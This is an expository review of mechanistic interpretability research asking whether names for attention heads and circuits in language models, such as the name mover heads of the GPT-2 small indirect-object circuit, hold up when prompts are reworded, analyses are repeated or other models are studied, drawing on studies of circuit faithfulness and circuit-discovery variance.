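# Do labels for parts of language models hold up across prompts, training runs and model families?

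## How parts of a model get their names, and what a name claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behavior by examining the computations inside it. Much of its vocabulary consists of names for parts of language models, such as induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text, and name mover heads, which copy a person's name into the answer. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also lists retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, and copy suppression heads, which make a model less likely to repeat a word. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) mentions truthfulness heads.

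Each of these names began as a short summary of experiments on particular prompts and models. Readers easily take it for something more permanent, like the name of an organ. Further experiments are needed to tell whether the name still fits after researchers reword the prompts, repeat the analysis, retrain the model or study a different one. The answer depends a good deal on what the person using the name meant by it.

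### The parts

The models discussed here are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry one running vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds two contributions to it, one from a set of attention heads and one from a block of neurons, the MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token's vector and everything that earlier layers have added. At the end, the model turns the last position's vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can remove one and see what changes, which is a large part of why naming them looks feasible.

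An attention head moves information from one token position to another. Its output at position i is

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · M xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that the head at position i gives to position j, and M is a matrix fixed by training. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". If a head at the last word gives "Mary" 0.6 of its attention, it adds 0.6 times the "Mary" vector, transformed by M, to the residual stream at the last word. So A determines where the head reads and M determines what it writes. M is the same for every text, but the model computes a new A for each one. A name like "name mover" has to be right about both, and observing A on one set of prompts doesn't establish what it will be on another.

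A neuron is simpler. It is one number per position, which the MLP computes by applying a nonlinear function to a weighted sum. A direction is a weighted combination of many such numbers, a line in the space of activations along which some concept is supposed to vary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* why researchers use both. Inside the MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so single neurons are natural candidates for a meaning. Nothing singles out individual coordinates of the residual stream in this way, so researchers need some method to find the meaningful directions there, and the name then depends on the method as well as the model.

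### Ways of assigning a name

The easiest way to name a head is to look at its attention pattern, the weights A. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) did this for translation models in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, using explicit thresholds. They called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position, such as the previous token, at least 90% of the time. They called it syntactic if it picked out a given grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than a rule that always guesses the relation's most common position. A head can meet the syntactic threshold and still miss the relation more often than not. In one of their English–Russian models, the best head for getting from a verb to its subject qualified with an accuracy of 45%, against 35% for the guessing rule.

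An attention pattern also doesn't show whether the model's output depends on the head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers swapped in very different attention weights and got the same predictions. Voita and colleagues later found fairly good support for their names by pruning their models. With 17 of 48 encoder heads left, the remaining heads still performed every named function.

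Researchers usually name neurons and directions after the text that activates them most. A researcher runs a large body of text through the model, sorts it by how strongly the neuron responds, reads the top of the list and names what those passages share. This method misses weaker responses, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Language models now often write the descriptions, and researchers score a description by how well it predicts the neuron's activity on new text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, caution that such scores can be high even for random structure, and that a good score does not establish that the model uses the neuron for anything.

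A linear probe starts from the concept instead. The researcher collects activations from a layer, labels each one by, for example, whether the model went on to refuse the request, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's weights form a direction, which the researcher can name "refusal". High accuracy shows that one can decode refusal from this layer. Joshi and colleagues stress that it doesn't show that the layer computes refusal. Some earlier layer might encode a different concept that drives both the activations and the refusal.

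Ablation and activation patching intervene in the model, so they give evidence about causes. In ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution by replacing its output, then measures how much worse the model performs. The result depends on the replacement value. Zero is an arbitrary choice, since later layers may rely on the component's average output as a constant. Using that average instead avoids the problem, but it removes only the information that varies across the prompts used to compute the average. If a head always outputs some name, its average over many prompts will still indicate that a name is coming, so the ablation removes only the information about which name it is.

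Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give this recipe:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwriting one component's activation with the saved one.
3. See how far the answer has moved from Rome toward Paris, and repeat for every component of interest.

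Patching activations from a corrupted prompt into a good run tests whether the component is necessary for the behavior, while patching good activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results. For example, if either of two heads is enough by itself, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring either one repairs the answer. Patching also misses components that handle what the two prompts have in common. Swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that deal with the person, but not those that only establish that the answer is a country. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore limit any patching result to the prompts used to get it.

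### The circuit that gave us name movers

A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that together carry out a task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described a circuit in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) counts it among the earliest and best-known examples. The circuit's task is indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing the sentence about the store with "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

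The prompts came from fifteen templates, which Wang and colleagues filled at random from a list of 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects. In thirteen of the fifteen, one person gives or means to give the other something; in the remaining two, the pair have an argument and one of them speaks. A three-step procedure solves all of them:

1. Find the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
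2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 heads in seven classes implement this procedure. The table identifies each head by its layer and number, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role on the IOI prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal that a name has occurred before, and where |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a name to the token after it |
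| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal as the duplicate token heads, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name (S stands for subject) |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Make up for the name movers when these are missing |

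Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output with path patching, a variant of activation patching in which the swapped activation acts only along the direct route from one head to a chosen target. Three heads stood out for raising the right name's score, and they gave that name 0.59 of their attention on average. Wang and colleagues then tested separately whether these heads copy names, by passing name vectors through each head's fixed matrix. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for the three heads, against less than 20% for an average head. The label "name mover" is therefore supported by an intervention, an attention pattern and the weights.

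Some of the other labels have less evidence behind them. Head 5.8 is classed as an induction head although it puts less than a tenth of its attention on the token an induction head should attend to, and Wang and colleagues say they skipped further checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. The circuit's overall score doesn't settle which heads belong in it either. With the other heads ablated, the circuit's 26 heads reach 87% of the full model's margin between the two names, but a smaller set without the negative and backup heads came at least as close to the full model.

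### Four claims in one label

Someone who calls head 9.9 a name mover head might mean any of four things, and a different experiment could disprove each one.

| What the speaker might mean | What could refute it |
|---|---|
| Head 9.9 copies names on these prompts | New prompts for the same task |
| Copying names is all that head 9.9 does | Unrelated text |
| No other head copies names | Removing head 9.9 and finding that the model still copies them |
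| Other models have a head like it | Examining other models |

Read literally, the claim about "these prompts" covers only fifteen templates, so no new prompt could refute it. In practice people take it to cover the task, which makes a reworded prompt a fair test. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tried sentences with both names repeated in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

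The claim that a head does only one thing is much stronger, and the IOI experiments provide little evidence for or against it because they use only IOI sentences. There was already reason to doubt it in 2022, when Wang and colleagues noted that induction heads, which are named for predicting the next item of a repeated sequence, have a different role in their IOI circuit, where their output marks where the repeated name first appeared. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which identifies a head's possible operations from its weights, confirms that the name movers copy names and finds that they also implement many other relations.

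The original study contradicted the claim that nothing else does the same job. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the margin between the two names fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They called the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers, though only four had behaved much like name movers before the knockout. Even a collapse in the margin would not have established the claim. Joshi and colleagues point out that an ablation shows its effect on the prompts used, not that the behavior has a unique location.

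A head's number in one model doesn't identify its counterpart in another. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order is arbitrary, and researchers have to identify a counterpart by what it does. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the IOI circuit again in the larger GPT-2 medium, including a negative mover head. That head attended only to the second mention of the repeated name, while the negative mover heads in GPT-2 small attended to all the names. Whether it is the same kind of head depends on how much of the original description the label includes.

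In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) state the general form of this claim as the universality hypothesis, which holds that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They called their evidence anecdotal because it consisted of a couple of simple detectors, for curves and for changes in visual texture, that recurred in several image-recognition networks. Barez and colleagues now distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the same algorithms, from a strong version, in which their internal representations also converge. They judge that the strong version has less support.

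### Measuring agreement

Many tests of a label compare two lists of components. The usual measure is overlap, or IoU (intersection over union), which is the number of items common to all the lists divided by the number that appear in any of them. Suppose one analysis picks heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.7, and a second picks 9.9, 10.0 and 11.10. The lists contain five different heads and share two of them, so the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. If a third analysis picks 7.3 and 9.9, the three lists contain six different heads and share only one, so the overlap drops to 0.17. Adding a list cannot raise the overlap, so values for different numbers of lists are not comparable. Chance alone also produces a little overlap. Two random draws of 26 heads from GPT-2 small's 144 would share four or five on average, for an overlap of about 0.1.

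Merullo and colleagues compared the heads that matter most for IOI in GPT-2 medium with those that matter most for a task about the colors of objects. Of the 32 heads in at least one of the two circuits, 25 were in both, an overlap of 0.78. Those 25 make up 86% of the IOI circuit, so the reported percentage depends on which total is used.

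## Rewording the prompts in one model

Rewording the prompt is the easiest way to test a label. The model and the task stay the same, so if a head no longer fits its label, the cause is either the new wording or noise in the analysis. The IOI circuit is a good first case because its three-step procedure depends on one name occurring twice and the other only once, and one extra sentence can change that.

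### Repeating both names

Nainani and colleagues started from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and wrote two variants. DoubleIO prompts add "Mary was happy" in the middle, so both names occur twice. TripleIO prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times. The right answer is still "Mary". But on a DoubleIO prompt the procedure discards both names, leaving nothing to output, and on a TripleIO prompt a rule that suppresses the most repeated name would output "John". GPT-2 small does better than either rule. Its margin between the two names shrinks, but on DoubleIO prompts it still favors "Mary" by odds of about eight to one.

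Nainani and colleagues then ran the original 26-head circuit by itself on 200 prompts of each kind, with these results:

| Prompts | Faithfulness | Margin of the circuit alone | Margin of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.895 | 3.119 | 3.484 |
| "Mary" twice (DoubleIO) | 1.285 | 2.722 | 2.118 |
| "Mary" three times (TripleIO) | 2.586 | 3.174 | 1.227 |

Faithfulness here is the circuit's margin divided by the model's, so the ideal value is 1. On TripleIO prompts the circuit beats the model it is supposed to explain by a factor of 2.6. This comes from the way researchers run a circuit by itself:

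1. In the original prompts "Mary" occurs only once. Connections from her name to the duplicate token heads made little difference there, so Wang and colleagues left them out of the circuit.
2. Running the circuit alone means replacing everything outside it with averages, and that includes these connections.
3. In a DoubleIO prompt, the full model carries two repetition signals, one for "John" and one for "Mary". The averaging wipes out the signal for "Mary".
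4. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive a repetition signal for "John" only. They turn the name movers away from "John", and the name movers copy "Mary".

So the evaluation procedure points the circuit, but not the full model, to the right answer. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after the second mention of the subject. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", while in the isolated circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much. Duplicate token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 show the same difference. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to "John" even in the full model, which may be why the full model still gets most DoubleIO prompts right.

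To find out how the full model solves the variants, Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching. The same name movers and S-inhibition heads had the largest effects, and no new head stood out. They then restored the connections from the extra mentions of "Mary", which added 10 connections to the original 110 for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO. All the heads in the new circuits are also in the original, as are 92% of the connections for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. The new circuits' faithfulness is 0.77 and 0.78, respectively. Some of the overlap is guaranteed because the new circuits were made by adding to the original, so the lack of new heads in the path patching results is better evidence of reuse.

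On these prompts, the labels for individual heads held up better than the algorithm the heads were supposed to implement together. Two labels still needed adjusting. Nainani and colleagues shortened "S-inhibition" to "inhibition" because these heads can inhibit either name when both are repeated. The two previous token heads also no longer behave alike. Head 4.11 treats both names the same way, but head 2.2 attends far more to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is "Mary".

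### Prompts the model gets wrong

The circuit also fails to match the model on some prompts from the original templates. GPT-2 small picks the wrong name on about 0.9% of IOI prompts, too few to affect an average much. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, therefore separated the model's correct answers from its errors and checked how often the circuit picks the same name as the full model in each group. The original circuit matched the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right, but only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Three circuits found by automatic search methods matched between 11% and 42% of the errors.

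Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that had equally small margins, to test whether the errors were just close calls that any small disturbance could flip. The gap between errors and correct answers shrank in several tests on science questions with larger models, but it remained in every IOI setting.

They then searched for heads to put back into the circuit, each at a particular position in the sentence. On new prompts, 63 such additions raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure reached 41% at best. So the errors that the original circuit fails to reproduce depend on specific computations it leaves out.

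In one of these computations, some of the restored heads read the word for the object that changes hands, and their output affects the S-inhibition heads. Zhang and colleagues replaced the information from that word's position with what it would have been if the object had been "snack". This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. When they repeated the replacement while holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The S-inhibition heads were named for their response to a repeated name, but the object word can also change their output.

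A second omitted computation uses five heads in the first layer, which write at the position of the name that occurs only once and make the name movers less likely to retrieve that name. Wang and colleagues had classed two of the five, heads 0.1 and 0.10, as duplicate token heads, but here they act at a word that isn't a duplicate.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found a much larger effect of the object word. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of 45 prompts with "the keys" as the object, against 19 of 255 with seven other objects. Their test was stricter, since the first word the model generated had to be the right name, so many of the failures may be some other word rather than the wrong person. They also looked for a cause among sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that a second network learns from the model's activations. An online catalogue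 already described the feature most strongly associated with failure as "cryptographic keys", which suggested interference from another sense of the word. But removing the feature lowered accuracy on the "keys" prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%. In four new samples of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed high, but a different feature was most strongly associated with failure each time.

### Same heads, different inputs

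Researchers find circuits like the one for IOI by averaging over many prompts, which hides differences between the prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. To find what caused a head to attend to a token, their method splits the residual stream into the contributions of earlier components along the directions that matter for that head's attention. It then removes the most important contributions one at a time until the head stops attending to the token. The removed contributions are the head's incoming signals, and the method repeats these steps for the heads that sent them.

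Franco and colleagues applied this to IOI prompts in two name orders and fifteen wordings, keeping only prompts that the model answered correctly. They grouped circuits that had many signals in common. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two distinct clusters, one for each name order, with no clear grouping by wording within them. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording. A researcher who varied only the opening words would conclude that IOI circuits are stable in GPT-2 small and unstable in Pythia-160M, but varying only the name order could change which model's circuits appear more stable.

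Name mover head 9.9 shows what changes in GPT-2 small. It copies the right name under both orders, but the signals that lead it there are different:

- When the recipient comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 9.9 finds the name through this signal.
- When the recipient comes first, that signal would pick out the wrong person. Head 9.9 instead receives more general signals about parallel and repeated structure.

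The descriptions call for some caution because a language model wrote them, another model judged them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that fit better than chance. The clusters don't depend on the descriptions. Translating the prompts produced a similar result in mGPT, a multilingual model. It used many of the same components for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts, but some of the signals between those components were specific to one language.

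This is compatible with the complete overlap of heads that Nainani and colleagues reported, because they compared lists of heads, which stay the same when the heads receive different inputs. Lists of connections usually agree less. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found circuits for 1,000 individual prompts about subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb. In GPT-2 small, the prompt templates split into two groups. Circuits within a group shared many connections, but circuits from different groups shared almost none. Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks, IOI and number comparison.

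*Query Circuits* (2025) gives a somewhat more favorable result for IOI. It compares 500-connection circuits for paraphrases of one randomly chosen prompt with each other and with a circuit averaged over 1,000 prompts. All the circuits shared 66 connections, about 13% of each. This suggests a common core, although it comes from a single example.

### Recalling a fact or copying a falsehood

The most thorough test of rewording outside IOI is a replication of *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024). The original study used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can complete this by recalling "Apple" or by copying "Google", and GPT-2 small copied in 96% of 10,000 cases. To find the heads responsible, Ortu and colleagues used the logit lens, which passes intermediate results through the model's final output matrix. Applied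 to a single head, it shows how much the head raises or lowers each word's score.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in favor of the fact. They worked by lowering the score of "Google" and did little to promote "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these two heads' attention to the false answer by five, the share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia 6.9B, a similar change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%. Wang and colleagues had called the two GPT-2 small heads negative name movers. Their three name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, strongly promoted the false answer, which they copy from the prompt. So both labels carried over quite well from people's names to companies and countries.

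Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the study and then varied the prompts. They first had to repair the data, which Ortu and colleagues had meant to limit to facts that the model completes correctly when the prompt contains no false statement. Only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts met this condition for GPT-2 small, and 9,137 did for Pythia 6.9B.

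After new filtering, the main results held up in both models. Attention heads contributed more to the competition than the MLPs did, a few heads in the later layers dominated it, and the heads that favored the fact did so by suppressing the copy. Ortu and colleagues had also claimed that factual information is located at the subject of the sentence ("iPhone") in the early layers. Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed this for GPT-2 small but not for Pythia 6.9B, and they judged that even the original Pythia results didn't support it.

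Next they changed the first word of the prompt and tried a question format, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The table shows the share of answers that were factual before and after they boosted heads 10.7 and 11.10, counting only prompts where GPT-2 small gave either the factual or the false answer. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows the factor by which the boost raised the odds of a factual answer.

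| Prompt begins with | Factual, before | Factual, after boost | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Review" | 1.9% | 30.8% | 23 |
| "Fact Check" | 3.4% | 32.1% | 13 |
| "Verify" | 4.3% | 42.7% | 17 |
| "Redefine" | 5.0% | 46.1% | 16 |
| "Validate" | 6.3% | 50.2% | 15 |
| "Assess" | 6.4% | 49.1% | 14 |
| "Redefine", then a question | 49.8% | 94.0% | 16 |

Rewording the prompt as a question had about as large an effect as boosting the two heads. Dotsinski and colleagues attribute this to the repetition in the original format, which makes the model more likely to end the second sentence the same way as the first. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the questions came from a smaller, separately filtered set of 4,329 prompts. In Pythia 6.9B, the question format reversed the original result, giving the factual answer the higher average score. The false answer's score fell by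 about 20% in GPT-2 small and by less than 10% in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Dotsinski and colleagues conclude that the effect of the boost depends largely on the first word. It does when measured in percentage points, since "Validate" ends up almost 20 points above "Review". But the boost multiplies the odds of a factual answer by between 13 and 23 under every wording, including the question format. This suggests that the two heads suppress copying about as strongly each time, and that the wording mainly determines how strong the tendency to copy was to begin with. That would support the label, but it would also mean that adjusting these heads can't be relied on to produce a fixed share of factual answers.

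The 94% covers only the prompts that the model answered with either the fact or the falsehood. With the question format and the boost together, about a third of the prompts got some other answer, so the factual share of all prompts was only 64%. This fits heads that suppress a copied word, but not a label like "factual recall head".

The topic of the prompts made a larger difference. Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the prompts into 26 categories and found that more than half were about cars or computers. Most of these prompts are about which company makes a product, and the product's name tends to begin with the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". This probably explains why factual information had seemed to be located at the subject. In categories such as arts and entertainment, where the subject rarely contains the answer, neither answer scored highly at that position.

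The boost, too, produced a majority of factual answers only for cars, computers, and internet and telecom. In every other category the model still gave the false answer more often, and slightly different heads contributed most. The boost had even less effect on a second dataset with other topics, though only 228 prompts remained after filtering. The categories differ in topic, questions and difficulty, so it isn't clear which of these explains the variation.

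Finally, Dotsinski and colleagues ran the original format on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model from Meta. One head, 27.20, clearly favored the false answer, while the contributions in favor of the fact were spread over many heads. They switched off head 27.20 and, separately, boosted the two heads that most favored the fact. Both changes raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Llama's heads may be less specialized, or the logit lens may fail to detect the specialized ones. About half of the score for both answers appeared only in the last layer, which suggests that the method doesn't capture something in Llama.

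### The order of the evidence

Changing the order of a prompt's contents can also change which heads matter. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) showed this in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, using artificial prompts that keep almost everything else fixed. They gave Pythia-410M strings of 200 letters, a mixture of Bs and Cs, and measured how far its preference between two unrelated words, "various" and "successful", shifted when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. Neither word is correct. For each of four orderings, they searched for a small set of heads that accounts for this shift.

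| Order of the letters | Size of the shift | Heads selected | Share of shift removed by ablating them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.24 | 1 | 91% |
| All Cs first | 1.97 | 12 | 66% |
| Alternating | 1.66 | 3 | 92% |
| Random | 3.18 | about 7 | 87% |

The number of heads depends partly on the search, which stops when a set passes two thresholds or reaches twelve heads. The shift for "all Bs first", where the search found a single head, was also much smaller. Li and colleagues therefore compared sets of eight heads for every ordering and tested each set on the other orderings. They patched in the heads' average outputs from prompts with the other number of Bs and checked how closely this reproduced the shift. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no improvement over leaving the heads alone. Scores ranged from 0.89 to −0.84, so patching a set that works well for one ordering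 can be worse than leaving the heads alone for another.

Other changes had less effect. When Li and colleagues reworded the cue at the end of the prompt, the same heads accounted for 64% to 93% of the shift. Changing the answer words gave mixed results. With "yes" and "no", ablating the original heads removed 77% of the shift, compared with 81% for heads selected for those words. With "cat" and "dog", the figures were 38% and 64%. In a scan of 256 word pairs under all four orderings, the original heads passed both thresholds in only 6% of cases.

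Li and colleagues also tested the heads on ordinary sentences. They gave Pythia-410M sixteen reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and asked whether one state had more support than the other. The model was right 77% of the time. Ablating eight heads selected with letter strings and yes/no answers lowered its accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points, and ablating heads selected on the reports themselves lowered it by 15.2. The heads selected with letter strings therefore contribute to this task, but perhaps not by weighing evidence. Li and colleagues point out that these heads might just help to write "yes" or "no". Calling them "evidence heads" would require a test that separates the two possibilities.

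### What a change in the circuit can mean

Circuits can differ even when the wording is the same, so the difference between circuits for two wordings has to be compared with that baseline. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, which studies how models grade text. They used five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, all much larger than GPT-2 small. In the two models they retraced with paraphrased instructions, the new circuits overlapped with the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped with each other, so paraphrasing had hardly any effect by that standard. Renaming the labels of the prompt's fields reduced the overlap noticeably.

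Changing the form of the answer had a larger effect. When Feldhus and colleagues prompted Gemma-3-12B to judge grammar with a rating from 1 to 5 or a category, the model used 3 of the 17 heads they analyzed for both formats, 9 only for the rating and 5 only for the category. They argue that a shared part of the model computes the judgment and that separate heads in the last layers turn it into the requested answer. If so, rewording a prompt to change the form of the answer can change many of the heads the model uses without changing the computation of interest.

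The circuit can also change because the model no longer succeeds at the task. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87% with digits, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian. For each format, they selected the 1% of neurons with the most influence on the answer. The overlap with the neurons selected for digits was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. Chance would give about 0.005, so the word formats do share some neurons with digits, but most of the neurons differ.

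Models with more overlap in English solved more of the English problems (a correlation of 0.75), and within a model, correct answers relied more on the neurons for digits than wrong answers did. Low overlap may mean that the model often fails to do arithmetic at all when the numbers are words, so it doesn't show that the neurons for digits have the wrong label. The IOI variants are a better test of whether a label holds, because GPT-2 small still solves most of them.

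Even where the model succeeds, new wordings can refute a label more easily than they can confirm it. One sentence in which head 9.9 stopped copying names would be enough to restrict its label, but successful tests can never cover every sentence. Wu and colleagues argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be infeasible because the possible templates are endless. A label for a single head is a narrower claim. Head 9.9 can remain a name mover when the signals that guide it change, as long as "name mover" describes only what the head copies, not how it finds the name.

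Rewording prompts provides little evidence about stronger interpretations of a label, such as the claim that a head does only one thing. These experiments also keep the weights fixed, so they cannot show whether training reliably produces a role or the role arose by chance in one run.

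## Repeating the analysis on the same model

Repeating a circuit analysis on the same model, with the same task and the same kind of prompt, often produces a different circuit. The difference must come from the sample of prompts or from the method, so a label that depends on either partly describes the measurement as well as the model.

### How a search algorithm chooses connections

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit largely by hand. Researchers now often leave the search to an algorithm such as ACDC (automatic circuit discovery). It treats the model as a network in which every attention head and MLP can send its output to every later one. Pythia-410M has about 80,000 of these connections. ACDC prunes them in four steps:

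1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version that lacks the information needed for the task.
2. Starting near the output, take one connection and replace what it carries with what it would carry on the corrupted prompt.
3. If this changes the model's next-token probabilities by less than a chosen threshold, leave the connection out for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Go on to the next connection, with all earlier removals still in place.

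Because each removal affects the later tests, small differences can change which connections ACDC keeps. Suppose that connections A and B carry the same information, the model needs only one of them, and the threshold is 0.001. With one sample of prompts, removing A changes the output by 0.0009, so ACDC drops A and then has to keep B. With another sample, the change is 0.0011, so ACDC keeps A and may drop B. If it does, both circuits work, but one contains B and the other contains A.

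### How much the scores vary

The effect of a single connection also varies a lot from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for every connection in GPT-2 small. The score of connection e on prompt x is

score(e, x) = Y(x, with e taken from the corrupted prompt) − Y(x, unchanged)

where Y measures success on the task, for example by the margin between the right and the wrong name. The standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often close to half its mean. Exact scores take too long to compute for large models, so researchers usually estimate them from gradients, which predict the effect of a change without making it. With the simplest gradient method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

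Méloux and colleagues then repeated entire searches, using a gradient method, on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. When they resampled the original prompts at random, allowing repeats, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. New prompts from the same generator gave 0.79 and paraphrased prompts 0.80. One likely reason for the lower overlap with resampling is that a sample with repeats contains only about 63% of the original prompts on average, so each search used fewer distinct prompts. They tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap of at least 0.8 across at least 100 such resamples before calling a circuit stable.

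Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. In one task, the model has to complete a phrase like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of the prompts, so neither was clearly better. For IOI, the lowest overlap was 0.071, between circuits with at most 12 connections. Those circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of the prompts, so comparing them reveals little about whether good circuits agree.

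### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Different circuits may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task. Each prompt consists of five random words, a sixth word, ten more words as a distraction, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth word. This rule applies to any words, so the researchers could vary how common the words were in the model's training data without changing the task.

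They sorted lowercase words into four frequency bands of 703 words each, with the same mix of word lengths in every band. For a fifth condition, the control, they sampled words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They drew three separate sets of prompts for each condition and ran ACDC on every set in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits. The smallest model is a poor test case because it gets only 30% to 67% of the prompts right, depending on the condition. The other four get at least 92.9% right in every condition.

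| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy of circuit on its own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits for different conditions overlap less than circuits for the same condition. The difference is statistically reliable in every model, but it is only 0.013 to 0.032. Most of the disagreement between circuits appears even when word frequency stays the same. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three repeats, yet a circuit from one repeat worked about as well on the prompts from another.

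Bayat Makou and colleagues next counted in how many of the five conditions ACDC selected each connection. The connections selected in all five form a strict core, which on its own reaches 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. A looser core of connections selected in at least three conditions recovers at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70M. This looser core varies somewhat between conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, its versions for different conditions have an overlap of 0.66, compared with 0.37 for the full circuits.

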